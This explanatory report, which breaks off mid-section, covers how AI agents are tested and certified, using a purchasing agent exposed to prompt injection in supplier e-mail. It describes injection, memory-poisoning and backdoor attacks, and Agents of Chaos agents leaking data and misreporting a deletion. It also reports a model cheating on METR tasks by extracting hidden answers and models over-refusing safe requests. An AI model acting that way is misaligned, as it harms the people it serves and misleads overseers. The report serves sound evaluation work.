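# Pass/fail safety certificates and capability scores for AI agents, and whether different auditors' results can be compared

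## What a safety certificate for an AI agent claims

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act over several steps. Unlike a chatbot that only answers its user, an agent can open a web page, call another program, send a message or spend money before anyone looks at the result. A safety certificate for an agent is an organisation's signed statement that the agent met a stated standard. The organisation usually bases this statement at least partly on tests, in which it runs the agent many times under conditions it chooses and counts what goes wrong.

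*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's certificate to the one a web browser checks to confirm who owns a website. It points out that anyone who relies on an agent's certificate has to verify both that its claims are true and that it belongs to the agent they are dealing with. The second check is harder than it sounds, because two copies of one model can have different tools, memories and users, and can behave differently as a result.

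### A purchasing agent and two auditors

Suppose a company wants an agent to do its purchasing. The agent reads e-mail from suppliers, compares offers and places orders. Most of the e-mail is honest, but some may contain a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker hopes the model will treat as an instruction. For example, the attacker might write that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the agent should pay the outstanding balance into a new account. Before giving the agent a budget, the company wants to know how often the agent would follow such instructions, so it hires auditor A. One of the company's large customers does not want to rely on A's result and hires auditor B. Here, "auditor" means the organisation that tests the agent and reports the result, not the language model that some automated tests use to write the attacks.

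Auditor A puts a poisoned e-mail in the agent's inbox, tells the agent to reorder printer paper, and lets it run until it places an order, refuses or runs out of steps. This is one episode, a complete test run of an agent on one task. A's test suite is its fixed, versioned collection of such tasks, with the rules for scoring them. The harness is the software around the model during the test: the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the limits on steps and cost. The harness can decide the outcome. If A's simulated ordering system asks for confirmation before every payment and the company's real one does not, A has tested a safer agent than the one the company will run.

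Suppose the suite has 40 tasks, each containing an attack, and A runs every task five times. The agent pays the attacker in six of the 200 episodes. A reports a score, a number that records the degree of success or failure. Here the score is the attack success rate, the share of attacked episodes in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, which is 3 percent.

Auditor B runs the same 40 tasks five times each in the same harness and sees the same behaviour, but counts a task as failed if any of its five runs goes wrong. If the six bad episodes fall in six different tasks, B reports 6 out of 40, or 15 percent. Neither auditor has made a mistake; they used the same test suite with different evaluation functions. An evaluation function is the full rule that takes an agent and a test suite and returns a result. It includes the harness, the number of runs, the method of combining their results,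 and the judge, which is the person or model that grades each episode.

A certificate turns the score into a pass or a fail. If both auditors require a failure rate of 5 percent or less, A certifies the purchasing agent and B rejects it. Many schemes would add ordered tiers, each with its own set of permissions. On the lowest tier, the agent might only draft orders for a person to approve, and on the next it might spend up to $500 without approval. An error in the score could then give the agent a spending limit that is too high or too low.

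### Asking for a verdict and a score at once

A pass/fail verdict hides how often an agent fails. An agent that fails in 0.1 percent of episodes and one that fails in 4.9 percent would hold the same certificate from auditor A. A score alone preserves the difference, but each buyer then has to decide what is good enough. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) explicitly asks for both. Ruan groups the tests by type of threat: whether injected text or a hijacked goal can turn the agent from its task, whether its reasoning stays consistent under hostile input, whether it refuses requests outside its remit, and whether it resists attempts to talk it into a different persona. Each category should become a computable evaluation function that returns "a binary pass/fail certificate and a continuous capability score". Together, the two outputs should make it possible to assign tiers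 and compare different auditors' results.

This passage is a research plan from a roadmap of open problems, in a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. The paper's wider design relies on third-party auditors, whose certificates would serve as an agent's professional licence. But nobody has specified which tests make up a valid audit, and Ruan concedes that without this specification, different auditors' results cannot be compared. Ruan also lists the certificate's format, the procedure for renewing and revoking it, and the link between tiers and permissions as gaps. Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, and the certificates would be stored on the NetX blockchain, which the paper promotes along with its token. A tamper-proof record would show that A reported 3 percent and B reported 15, but it would not reconcile the two results.

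The proposal treats two problems as one, though they need different solutions. Returning a score with the verdict addresses the loss of information. Comparing results across auditors requires A and B to compute the same function, which reporting two outputs does not ensure. Requiring the function to be computable does help, because an auditor who must write out the full rule has to state the harness, the number of runs and the grading method. B's customer could then at least see why the two figures differ.

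### Three questions under one certificate

Ruan's phrase "capability score" is an odd name for the result of a test of resistance to attack, and the oddity matters. People ask at least three different things about an agent, and a single certificate can blur them:

- Can it do the task? For the purchasing agent, this is the share of ordinary orders it gets right.
- Can it do harm? A tester might ask it to forge a convincing invoice, or to find a way into a supplier's payment system.
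- Does it behave safely? The attack success rate belongs here, and so does any test of whether the agent keeps to its spending limit.

A high score is good news on task performance and on safe behaviour. On the ability to do harm it is alarming. An agent that scores 90 on all three has an average of 90, and the average is worthless, because a rise in it could mean that the agent got better at buying paper or better at fraud. (An attack success rate also runs the other way from the rest: low is good. Someone has to flip it before it goes anywhere near an average.)

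A tester also cannot infer the answer to one question from the answer to another. A purchasing agent that refuses every order has an attack success rate of zero. An agent too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions may well have the same rate, and a better model in the same harness might lose that protection. A certificate's implications also depend on who is reading it. Chan and colleagues suggest that weaker agents may be more susceptible to prompt injections from stronger ones, so a user might want their agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself and treat a certificate of high capability as a reason to avoid an agent.

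Some claims are much easier to support than others. Chan and colleagues' examples include claims about the tools an agent can reach, its capabilities, the level of autonomy its owner has authorised, and its handling of sensitive information. An auditor can check the list of tools by looking at the configuration, but it is harder to establish how the agent will behave when a stranger writes to it. Chan and colleagues hold that a certificate should at minimum contain only claims about what can feasibly be known, given the state of the science. They doubt, for instance, that anyone can yet put a useful bound on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. Auditor A can report that the agent paid the attacker in 6 of 200 episodes, on a named version of the suite and in a described harness, but certifying the agent as "secure against prompt injection" would go well beyond that evidence.

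A certificate that overclaims creates a false sense of security. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified the privacy practices of websites but often did not carry out the checks it claimed to make. They cite 2009 work by Edelman, which found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. They also note that a counterparty can sometimes inspect the work directly instead of relying on a certificate, for example by running software that checks an agent's code. A supplier who doubts an order can phone the buyer, but this doesn't work for thousands of orders.

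### AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1, a commercial certification scheme for AI agents, in 2025. Its more than 50 controls fall into six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a process that takes most organisations four to eight weeks. The vendor and the assessors first agree which agent is in scope. AIUC then looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and works with the vendor to close them. Next, AIUC runs technical tests, putting the agent through hostile scenarios and checking for hallucinations, prompt injections, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. The process ends with an audit, which gives a yes-or-no determination of whether the agent conforms to the standard.

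Fieldguide (2026), a vendor announcing its own certificate, says that the tests include thousands of adversarial scenarios and that the agent's behaviour is tested at least quarterly. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, adds that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC authorised to audit, so all three accounts come from businesses with a stake in the scheme.

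Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has long written about compliance certificates, is less enthusiastic. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he writes that AIUC creates the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible, which leaves obvious room for conflicts of interest. The vendor chooses an accredited auditor, who collects evidence and writes the report. A full audit takes place once a year, and AIUC runs technical retests every quarter in between. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest as well.

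AIUC-1 thus splits the job that auditor A did alone in the purchasing example. If A and B were both accredited AIUC-1 auditors, AIUC would run the technical tests for both, so the gap between 3 and 15 percent should not arise from their choice of method. They could still differ in how closely they check the paperwork, which matters because, Zeltser warns, documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. The framework also doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what it is certifying. Our company's supplier of purchasing software could, in principle, submit a version that drafts orders but cannot pay for them. According to Sensiba, AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so a certificate from spring and one from autumn may not certify quite the same thing.

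Unlike AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that buyers often meet alongside it, certifies an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes by which the organisation governs its use of AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The certification body first examines the documents and the design of the system, then whether the system works in operation. The certificate lasts three years, subject to annual surveillance audits. AIUC accredits its own auditors, whereas ISO 42001 auditors are accredited by outside bodies. Schellman, for example, holds its accreditation from ANAB, an American accreditation body.

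For the purchasing agent, an ISO 42001 certificate is evidence that the company has a process for assigning responsibility for its AI systems and managing their risks. It does not measure how often the agent pays the wrong account. AIUC-1 comes closer to measuring this for one agent in one deployment, but provides less evidence about how the company runs everything else. Sigman and Zeltser both treat the two as complements, and there is little reason to disagree.

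### Who now asks for independent audits

Legislators have also started to ask for outside scrutiny, mostly of the companies that build the largest models. Illinois has gone furthest. Senate Bill 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year to retain an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit requirement starts only on January 1, 2028. California's governor has signed two bills. SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, sets up a voluntary framework for Independent Verification Organizations that assess AI systems and models, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom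 Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. At the federal level there is only the White House accord of September 2026, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Its six corporate signatories agreed to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls work. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text establishes no common auditor or single testing methodology, and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves in regular meetings. Until they do, two of them could each publish a clean external audit based on entirely different tests.

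## Defining what the evaluation measures

Auditors A and B reported 3 percent and 15 percent for identical behaviour, so readers need to know the rule behind those figures before they can judge how risky the purchasing agent is. Such a rule is easier to write for one threat at a time. For example, it could cover only instructions hidden in supplier e-mail and exclude dishonest employees, bugs in the ordering software and everything else that can go wrong with a purchase.

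### The rule as a formula

Both auditors' rules have the same form:

F(a) = (1/n) · Σᵢ g( J(eᵢ₁), J(eᵢ₂), …, J(eᵢₖ) )

- a is the agent under test.
- n is the number of tasks in the suite. The sum runs over all of them, from i = 1 to n.
- k is the number of times the auditor runs each task.
- eᵢⱼ is the record of the j-th episode on task i, in a fixed harness.
- J is the grading rule. It returns 1 if the episode contains a failure and 0 if it does not.
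- g combines the k grades for one task into a single number. A takes their average. B takes the highest, which is 1 as soon as any run fails.

In the purchasing example, n is 40 and k is 5.

The formula omits two things the auditor cares about: the full range of e-mails an attacker might send, of which the 40 tasks are only a sample, and whether the agent actually failed, as opposed to whether the judge decided it did. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers should define both before comparing any results. Their "probabilistic threat model" consists of a criterion for a successful attack, a distribution over the attacker's possible goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can reach. For the purchasing agent, the conditions might be that the attacker can send any e-mail from an outside address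 but cannot see the agent's prompts or touch its tools.

### How the choices move the result

The attack success rate depends first on the choice of tasks. If A added 40 crude attacks that no current model falls for, the same agent's rate would drop from 3 percent to 1.5 percent. Badly chosen tasks can also raise the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts in the political activities category, they found that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. Answering the harmless prompts makes a model look more vulnerable than it is. A would make the same mistake if it failed the agent for paying a supplier's new account when the supplier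 really had changed banks.

The harness matters at least as much. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, a framework that checks every step of a run against hidden rules about which tools, records and recipients are off limits. On its scale, where 1 means no violations, GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and 0.34 in OpenAI's own Codex, where it carried out many more actions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower in OpenClaw (0.34) than in Anthropic's Claude Code (0.43). An auditor who tests in the wrong harness therefore can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

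Then A has to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose that, besides the six completed payments, the agent submitted the payment in ten other episodes but the bank's daily limit blocked it. The failure rate is 3 percent if A counts only completed payments but 8 percent if A counts all attempts, and the agent then no longer meets a 5 percent limit. Counting attempts is safer unless the certificate covers only companies with the same bank limit.

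The judge needs evidence that does not come from the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that claimed to have deleted a secret when the agent's owner could still see the e-mail in the mailbox. For a payment, the bank's records are better evidence than the agent's report.

Even with good evidence, judges make mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how these affect the reported failure rate. Let α be the true failure rate, t the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless episodes that it wrongly flags. The expected reported rate is t·α + f·(1 − α). When failures are rare, false alarms distort this rate more than missed failures do. Suppose the true rate is 3 percent and the judge catches 90 percent of failures. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless episodes, A will report 4.6 percent on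 average. If it wrongly flags 5 percent, A will report 7.6 percent on average, and most of the reported failures will be false alarms.

A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores both agents, because the judge can err differently on each. In an example from the same paper, two systems each fail half the time and the judge scores 80 percent of each system's outputs correctly, yet the expected measured failure rates are 60 and 46 percent.

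### One attempt or many

Suppose each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1 percent, the probability of at least one success is 4.9 percent in five attempts, 63 percent in 100 and 98 percent in 392.

Huang and colleagues tested a method for breaking a chat model's refusals by varying the settings that control how it samples its words. On Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, they reported a success rate of 89 percent, compared with 31 percent for an older method that adds a computed string of characters to the prompt. But their method drew 392 responses to each prompt, eight under each of 49 settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the older method drew only one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares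 two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

They also reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 responses at each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). The chance of at least one success in 49 still rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. In another test, they gave a model each of the 160 prompts 50 times at a high temperature, without a jailbreak, and got at least one successful response for 83 percent of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study reached 88 percent, though with a different judge.

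All this concerns old chatbots, but the arithmetic applies to agents too. If each of A's tasks carried a 3 percent risk per run, five runs would produce at least one failure in about 14 percent of tasks, close to what B reported. Suppose instead that five of the six bad episodes had come from one task and the sixth from another. A would still report 3 percent, but B would report failures in two of 40 tasks, or 5 percent, and would pass the agent. B's result depends on how the failures are spread across tasks as well as on how many there are.

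The right k depends on how many times the attacker can try. A company that wants to estimate its yearly losses needs the success rate per e-mail. A company that could not survive a single large fraud needs the chance of at least one success across all the e-mails a fraudster could send before being noticed. The formula only approximates that chance because it assumes the attempts are independent. It underestimates the chance if the fraudster rewrites the message after each refusal, and overestimates it if the fraudster resends the same text to an agent that has already flagged it.

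The auditor should fix k, the number of attempts, before the test. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for testers to specify attempt budgets in advance. In their synthesis, they avoided comparing numbers between papers whose protocols measured different quantities, and they gave no extra weight to a high attack success rate when the number of attempts or the judge was unclear.

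### Episodes that are neither a pass nor a fail

The grading rule J gives every episode a score of 0 or 1, but some episodes don't fit either score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was measuring a capability, the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

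GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement. It also believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the time horizon may depend on those choices as well as on how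 cheating is scored.

The purchasing test also has episodes that are hard to score. Suppose that in 100 of A's 200 episodes the agent found a price in the catalogue and never opened the poisoned e-mail. The attack success rate stays at 3 percent if A counts those episodes as safe, but rises to 6 percent (6 out of 100) if A drops them, and the agent then fails. Dropping them makes sense if the agent missed the e-mail by luck, but less sense if it regularly prefers the catalogue to e-mail, since that habit would protect the real company as well. A can defend either rule, provided it chose the rule before seeing the results.

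### Measuring usefulness alongside harmlessness

An agent can avoid paying fraudsters by refusing every order, so the suite also needs ordinary tasks. The simplest design pairs each task that contains an attack with a harmless version, such as the same order for printer paper with an honest e-mail in place of the attack. Some harmless versions should look suspicious, for example by including a real change of bank details that the agent can confirm in the supplier register. The auditor then reports the attack success rate alongside the share of harmless versions that the agent handled correctly.

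There is some evidence that current models score well on safety partly by refusing too much. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on nine existing safety benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had unsafe rates near zero on most of them, but complied with only 32 and 54 percent of the safe requests in the XSTest benchmark. Hu and colleagues attribute the good safety results partly to over-refusal. That seems plausible, but no model complied with more than 68 percent of the safe requests, so the test or its grading may explain some of the shortfall.

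With two numbers on the page, it is tempting to combine them. HarnessAudit does so by multiplication:

score = safety adherence × (0.7 × task completion + 0.15 × action validity + 0.15 × stability)

Safety adherence is the rule-following measure from the harness comparison above. Action validity covers whether the agent chose the right tools and targets and avoided needless steps. Stability covers how well it handles injected instructions, vague goals and broken tools. Multiplying has an advantage over averaging. An agent that breaks every rule scores zero, no matter how much work it finishes. An agent that does nothing has zero completion, so it can score at most 0.30 even if it follows every rule.

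The product still hides what a buyer most needs to know, as these results from Liu and colleagues show:

| Model and harness | Safety adherence | Task completion | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Kimi K2.6, OpenClaw | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same overall score, but one completes about half the work while breaking fewer rules, and the other completes four fifths of it while breaking more. A company choosing an agent to spend its money would be unlikely to consider them interchangeable. The paper's text gives 0.32 as the best overall score, but its own table contradicts this.

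The weights can also make a serious violation count for little. HarnessAudit scores safety adherence in three channels (tools, resources and information flow), subtracts 0.30 from a channel for each serious violation, and averages the three. One serious violation therefore lowers safety adherence from 1 to 0.90. The purchasing agent's typical failure, a payment to the wrong account, might have an even smaller effect. Because the agent is allowed to make payments, HarnessAudit treats this as the use of a permitted tool on a forbidden target. That lowers a component that makes up a fifth of action validity, which itself has a weight of 0.15. Sending the company's money to a fraudster could therefore lower the score by 3 points out of 100, unless another part of the scoring also penalizes it. More completed work can make up for more violations, so the safety factor, which Liu and colleagues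 call a gate, is not a gate in the strict sense of a minimum that no strength elsewhere can offset.

The same paper reports a less well-known but more helpful figure, the average safety adherence on tasks that the agent completed to at least a given degree. In the sample of tasks for which Liu and colleagues calculated it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score drops slightly, from 0.81 on tasks at least 20 percent complete to 0.76 on tasks at least 80 percent complete, while Kimi K2.6's drops from 0.68 to 0.31. Much of Kimi's apparent caution thus came from tasks it never got far with. An auditor could publish this figure next to the separate rates for safety and completion, and use the product only for sorting a long list of candidates, if at all.

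### From hijacked tools to damaged workspaces

Older agent tests mostly asked whether an attacker's text could make an agent use the wrong tool. The best known is probably from October 2024. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, sort attacks by the point at which the malicious text enters:

- the user's own request (direct prompt injection)
- the output of a tool, such as an e-mail reader (indirect prompt injection)
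- the stored memory from which the agent retrieves earlier plans (memory poisoning)
- the system prompt, where a hidden instruction waits for a trigger (the "Plan-of-Thought backdoor")

Mixed attacks, which combine several types of attack, succeeded in 84.30 percent of cases on average across 13 models of the time, the highest figure in the study.

Ruan cites the 84.30 percent as evidence that agents' existing defences are systematically insufficient. The figure holds for 2024, but it is weak evidence about a purchasing agent with a poisoned inbox. That agent faces indirect injection, for which Zhang and colleagues' average was 27.55 percent. Their attacker also has much more access than a fraudster who can only send e-mail. He can add his own tools to the agent's toolkit, the injected text contains instructions to use them by name, and the attack succeeds once the agent has used them all.

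By early 2026 the strongest models rarely failed the standard injection tests. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had attack success rates of zero on two of these suites, though results for weaker models varied widely between suites. Newer suites measure what an agent does to its surroundings. SABER, Hu and colleagues' own benchmark, has a coding agent work in a sandboxed software project, then examines the commands it ran and the state it left behind. Its 716 tasks cover three sources of harm, each with a counterpart in purchasing. A project file may contain malicious instructions, as a supplier's catalogue might. The agent may take a dangerous shortcut with no attacker involved, as a purchasing agent might by switching off the check for duplicate payments to get an order through. Or the surroundings may contain a warning that makes a normal request unsafe, such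 as a note in the supplier's file that payments are on hold.

SABER also records whether each run ended with the agent completing the task, stopping for safety reasons, or being unable to finish. This handles the problem of the weak but harmless agent better than a failure rate alone. Even the best of the 13 models committed harmful violations in more than 54 percent of runs, and none completed more than 31 percent of the tasks safely. Newer models may well do better, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the near-zero rates on older tests unless those tests missed something.

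HarnessAudit supports the same conclusion. Its 210 tasks are ordinary requests in fields such as finance, e-commerce and healthcare, with no malicious user. Agents most often broke the rules by using a reasonable tool on a record they were not allowed to access. A test suite that only counts calls to an attacker's tools would miss these violations.

### Making a repeatable test out of *Agents of Chaos*

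Shapira and colleagues tested AI agents to show that vulnerabilities exist, for which one example is enough, and they did not produce a failure rate. They gave the agents their own e-mail accounts, chat access and control of a virtual machine, and invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked for the social security number in an e-mail, and the agent refused. When asked to forward the whole e-mail, the agent sent it unredacted, including the number, bank account and medical details. Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to this kind of red teaming, because it doesn't involve comparing failure rates.

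Suppose auditor A wants to turn the forwarding trick into a task for the purchasing agent. A stranger who sounds busy will ask the agent to forward a thread that also contains another supplier's bank details. A would have to specify many details that the original study left open before the result could be meaningful as a rate.

The agents in the study could rewrite their own memory and operating instructions, so later attackers might face a different agent from earlier ones. To give every episode the same starting state, A would need to save the mailbox, the memory and the instruction files, and restore them before each one. The software also has to stay the same. Shapira and colleagues upgraded the agent framework in the middle of the study, and scheduled jobs had often failed to run before that. People also stepped in to install missing programs and restart stuck jobs, and A would have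 to rule out such help or write down exactly when it is allowed.

The attacker is harder to standardise. In another case, a researcher talked an agent into wiping its own e-mail setup to protect a secret. She rejected one half-measure after another and confirmed the drastic option when the agent asked. A could turn such a conversation into a fixed script, which is easy to repeat but stops working once the agent says something unexpected. A could instead use a prober, a language model that plays the attacker under set instructions and a message limit. This would keep some of the researcher's persistence, but the result would depend partly on the prober.

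A also needs a failure that a judge can check. For the wiped e-mail, a workable rule would be whether the owner can still read and send mail afterwards. The paper's label, "disproportionate response", describes the failure fairly but would be a poor grading rule. For the forwarding task, the judge can search every outgoing message for the other supplier's account number. Finally, A needs a count of attempts in order to calculate a failure rate. *Agents of Chaos* describes eleven kinds of failure and five episodes in which the agents resisted, but it was not designed to count how many attempts of each kind the researchers made. A would write dozens of versions of the request, run each one k times, and add matched versions in which the agent's owner asks for the same thread and should get it.

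The resulting test would measure how often one trick works, but it would never have revealed the trick in the first place. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks in general, which must limit the agent's permissions and contacts to what a fixed protocol can specify and score. So A would still want people to attack the agent freely, with successful attacks added to the next version of the suite.

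To repeat A's test, B needs more than the score. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write that checking a claim that a model refuses a certain share of harmful prompts requires the prompts, the judge's protocol, the model version and the scoring rubric. They find that developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the instructions to the graders. For an agent test, B also needs the saved starting state, the harness, the attacker's script or prober, and A's choice of k and g.

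## Setting the pass mark and deciding pass or fail

Both auditors in the purchasing example require a failure rate of 5 percent or less. That leaves open why the figure is 5 percent, and whether it applies to the test or to all the e-mail the agent will ever receive. The tolerable limit is the highest true failure rate that the certificate's users will accept. The pass mark is the result the agent must reach in the test. A test only samples the agent's behaviour, so the pass mark usually has to be stricter than the limit.

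### Where the tolerable limit comes from

One way to set the limit is to work out the expected harm. If an agent runs 10,000 episodes a month and fails in 1 percent of them, it fails 100 times a month. A company that knows what a typical failure costs can start from the monthly loss it could bear and work back to an acceptable failure rate. An attack success rate, however, applies only to episodes in which the agent is attacked. If one episode in 200 involves a poisoned e-mail, the agent faces 50 attacks a month, and a 1 percent attack success rate means one successful fraud every two months.

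The weak point of this method is its inputs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line. The paper focuses on the largest AI models, but estimates of fraud losses have the same problem on a smaller scale. If most successful attacks cost $500 and an occasional one costs $2 million, the average loss depends almost entirely on how often the $2 million loss happens. The paper recommends mapping the likelihood of each bad outcome against its severity. For the purchasing agent, that could mean a limit of 1 percent for ordering the wrong paper and 0.1 percent for paying the wrong account.

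A company can avoid estimating harm by comparing the agent with whatever the agent replaces. The same report recommends judging an increase in risk against an appropriate "base case". If the company's clerks pay 5 percent of the fraudulent invoices they receive, it might accept an agent that does no worse. But the agent could still do more harm at the same failure rate. Ten copies of an agent share the same weaknesses, so an email that fools one will probably fool the others around the same time, whereas ten clerks fall for different things. A poorly chosen base case can also allow too much risk. For example, if a vendor compares each version only with the previous one, the failure rate can rise a little with every release.

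Where nobody has good data on harm or on a reference system, experts can set the standard. Licensing exams often use the Angoff method, in which each member of a panel estimates the probability that a candidate who barely deserves to pass would answer each question correctly. The average over questions and panellists becomes the pass mark. For the purchasing agent, the panel would estimate how often a barely acceptable agent falls for each attack. If the panellists estimate 0 percent for each of 30 crude attacks and 8 percent for each of ten subtle ones, an agent passes if it falls for at most 2 percent of attacks overall. Unlike a flat limit, this mark depends on the difficulty of the test suite.

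A borderline purchasing agent is hard to imagine because nobody has the experience with such agents that an examiner of nurses has with borderline nurses. Few people can also tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance by intuition. For an agent that handles money, expected harm is probably the best starting point, with the other two methods as checks, because the company can at least roughly estimate the cost of a fraud. Raman and colleagues want several groups of stakeholders to deliberate over limits, and they settle for "good, not perfect" limits that err on the side of safety.

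### No failures in n episodes

Suppose the company chooses a limit of 1 percent, and the agent completes n episodes without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of n clean episodes is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely such a record becomes, so auditor A looks for the value of p at which it would happen only 5 percent of the time:

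(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95 percent upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at that confidence. For large n it is close to 3/n. The agent passes if the bound is no higher than the tolerable limit. When the agent fails in some episodes, A finds the bound the same way, using the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

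| Tolerable limit | Episodes needed with no failures | Episodes needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 95 percent describes the procedure, not any particular agent. If an agent is over the limit, an auditor who follows this rule will pass it at most 5 percent of the time. This doesn't mean that 95 percent of certified agents are under the limit. If nearly all the agents that vendors submit are over it, most of the certificates could be wrong.

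Now suppose A runs 300 episodes with a limit of 1 percent. With no failures, the bound is 0.99 percent and the agent passes. With one failure, the bound is about 1.6 percent and the agent does not pass. Agents with true failure rates below the limit will therefore often not pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 episodes without a failure. Even an agent with a rate of 0.1 percent fails at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

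A can be fairer to good agents only by running more episodes. With 1,049 episodes it can allow five failures, and the agent with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent passes 57 percent of the time. With 1,693 episodes it can allow ten, and the same agent passes 77 percent of the time.

The rule also changes the verdict in the original example, where the agent paid the attacker in six of 200 episodes and A certified it because 3 percent is below 5 percent. The upper bound for that result is about 5.8 percent, so A should not have issued the certificate if the company meant 5 percent as a limit on the true rate.

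GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, applied a rule of this kind to small controllers for simulated robots, which they had trained by trial and error. They treated each controller as a black box, as an auditor without access to a vendor's model would have to. Their limit was a 5 percent failure rate at 90 percent confidence. Passing takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten and 2,275 with 100. With 100 failures the observed rate is 4.4 percent, so a system whose failure rate is close to the limit needs a very large number of episodes to pass.

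One controller, which drove a simulated car, failed in 4.60 percent of 10,000 episodes. The upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10 percent, so it did not pass. Two choices by GS and colleagues decided that result. First, they counted an episode as a failure if the controller missed its goal or exceeded its safety budget. It missed the goal in 1.64 percent of episodes and exceeded the budget in 3.00 percent, and would have passed on either measure alone. Second, they tested each controller under nine combinations of noise and wanted all nine bounds to hold at once, so they divided the 10 percent error allowance by nine. Without that correction, the bound would have been about 4.9 percent and the controller would have passed. Both choices are sensible, but an auditor who made them after seeing the 4.60 percent failure rate could have chosen whether the controller passed.

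A bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. In another of their simulations, a controller that passed with a failure rate of 2.9 percent failed in 39 percent of episodes after the researchers added a little noise to its sensors. A new style of supplier e-mail could have a similar effect on the purchasing agent, and running more episodes with the old style would not reveal it.

### False passes, false fails and guard bands

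A false pass certifies an agent whose true failure rate is over the limit, and a false fail rejects one whose rate is under it. If the pass mark equals the limit, an agent whose true rate is close to the limit has about an even chance of passing.

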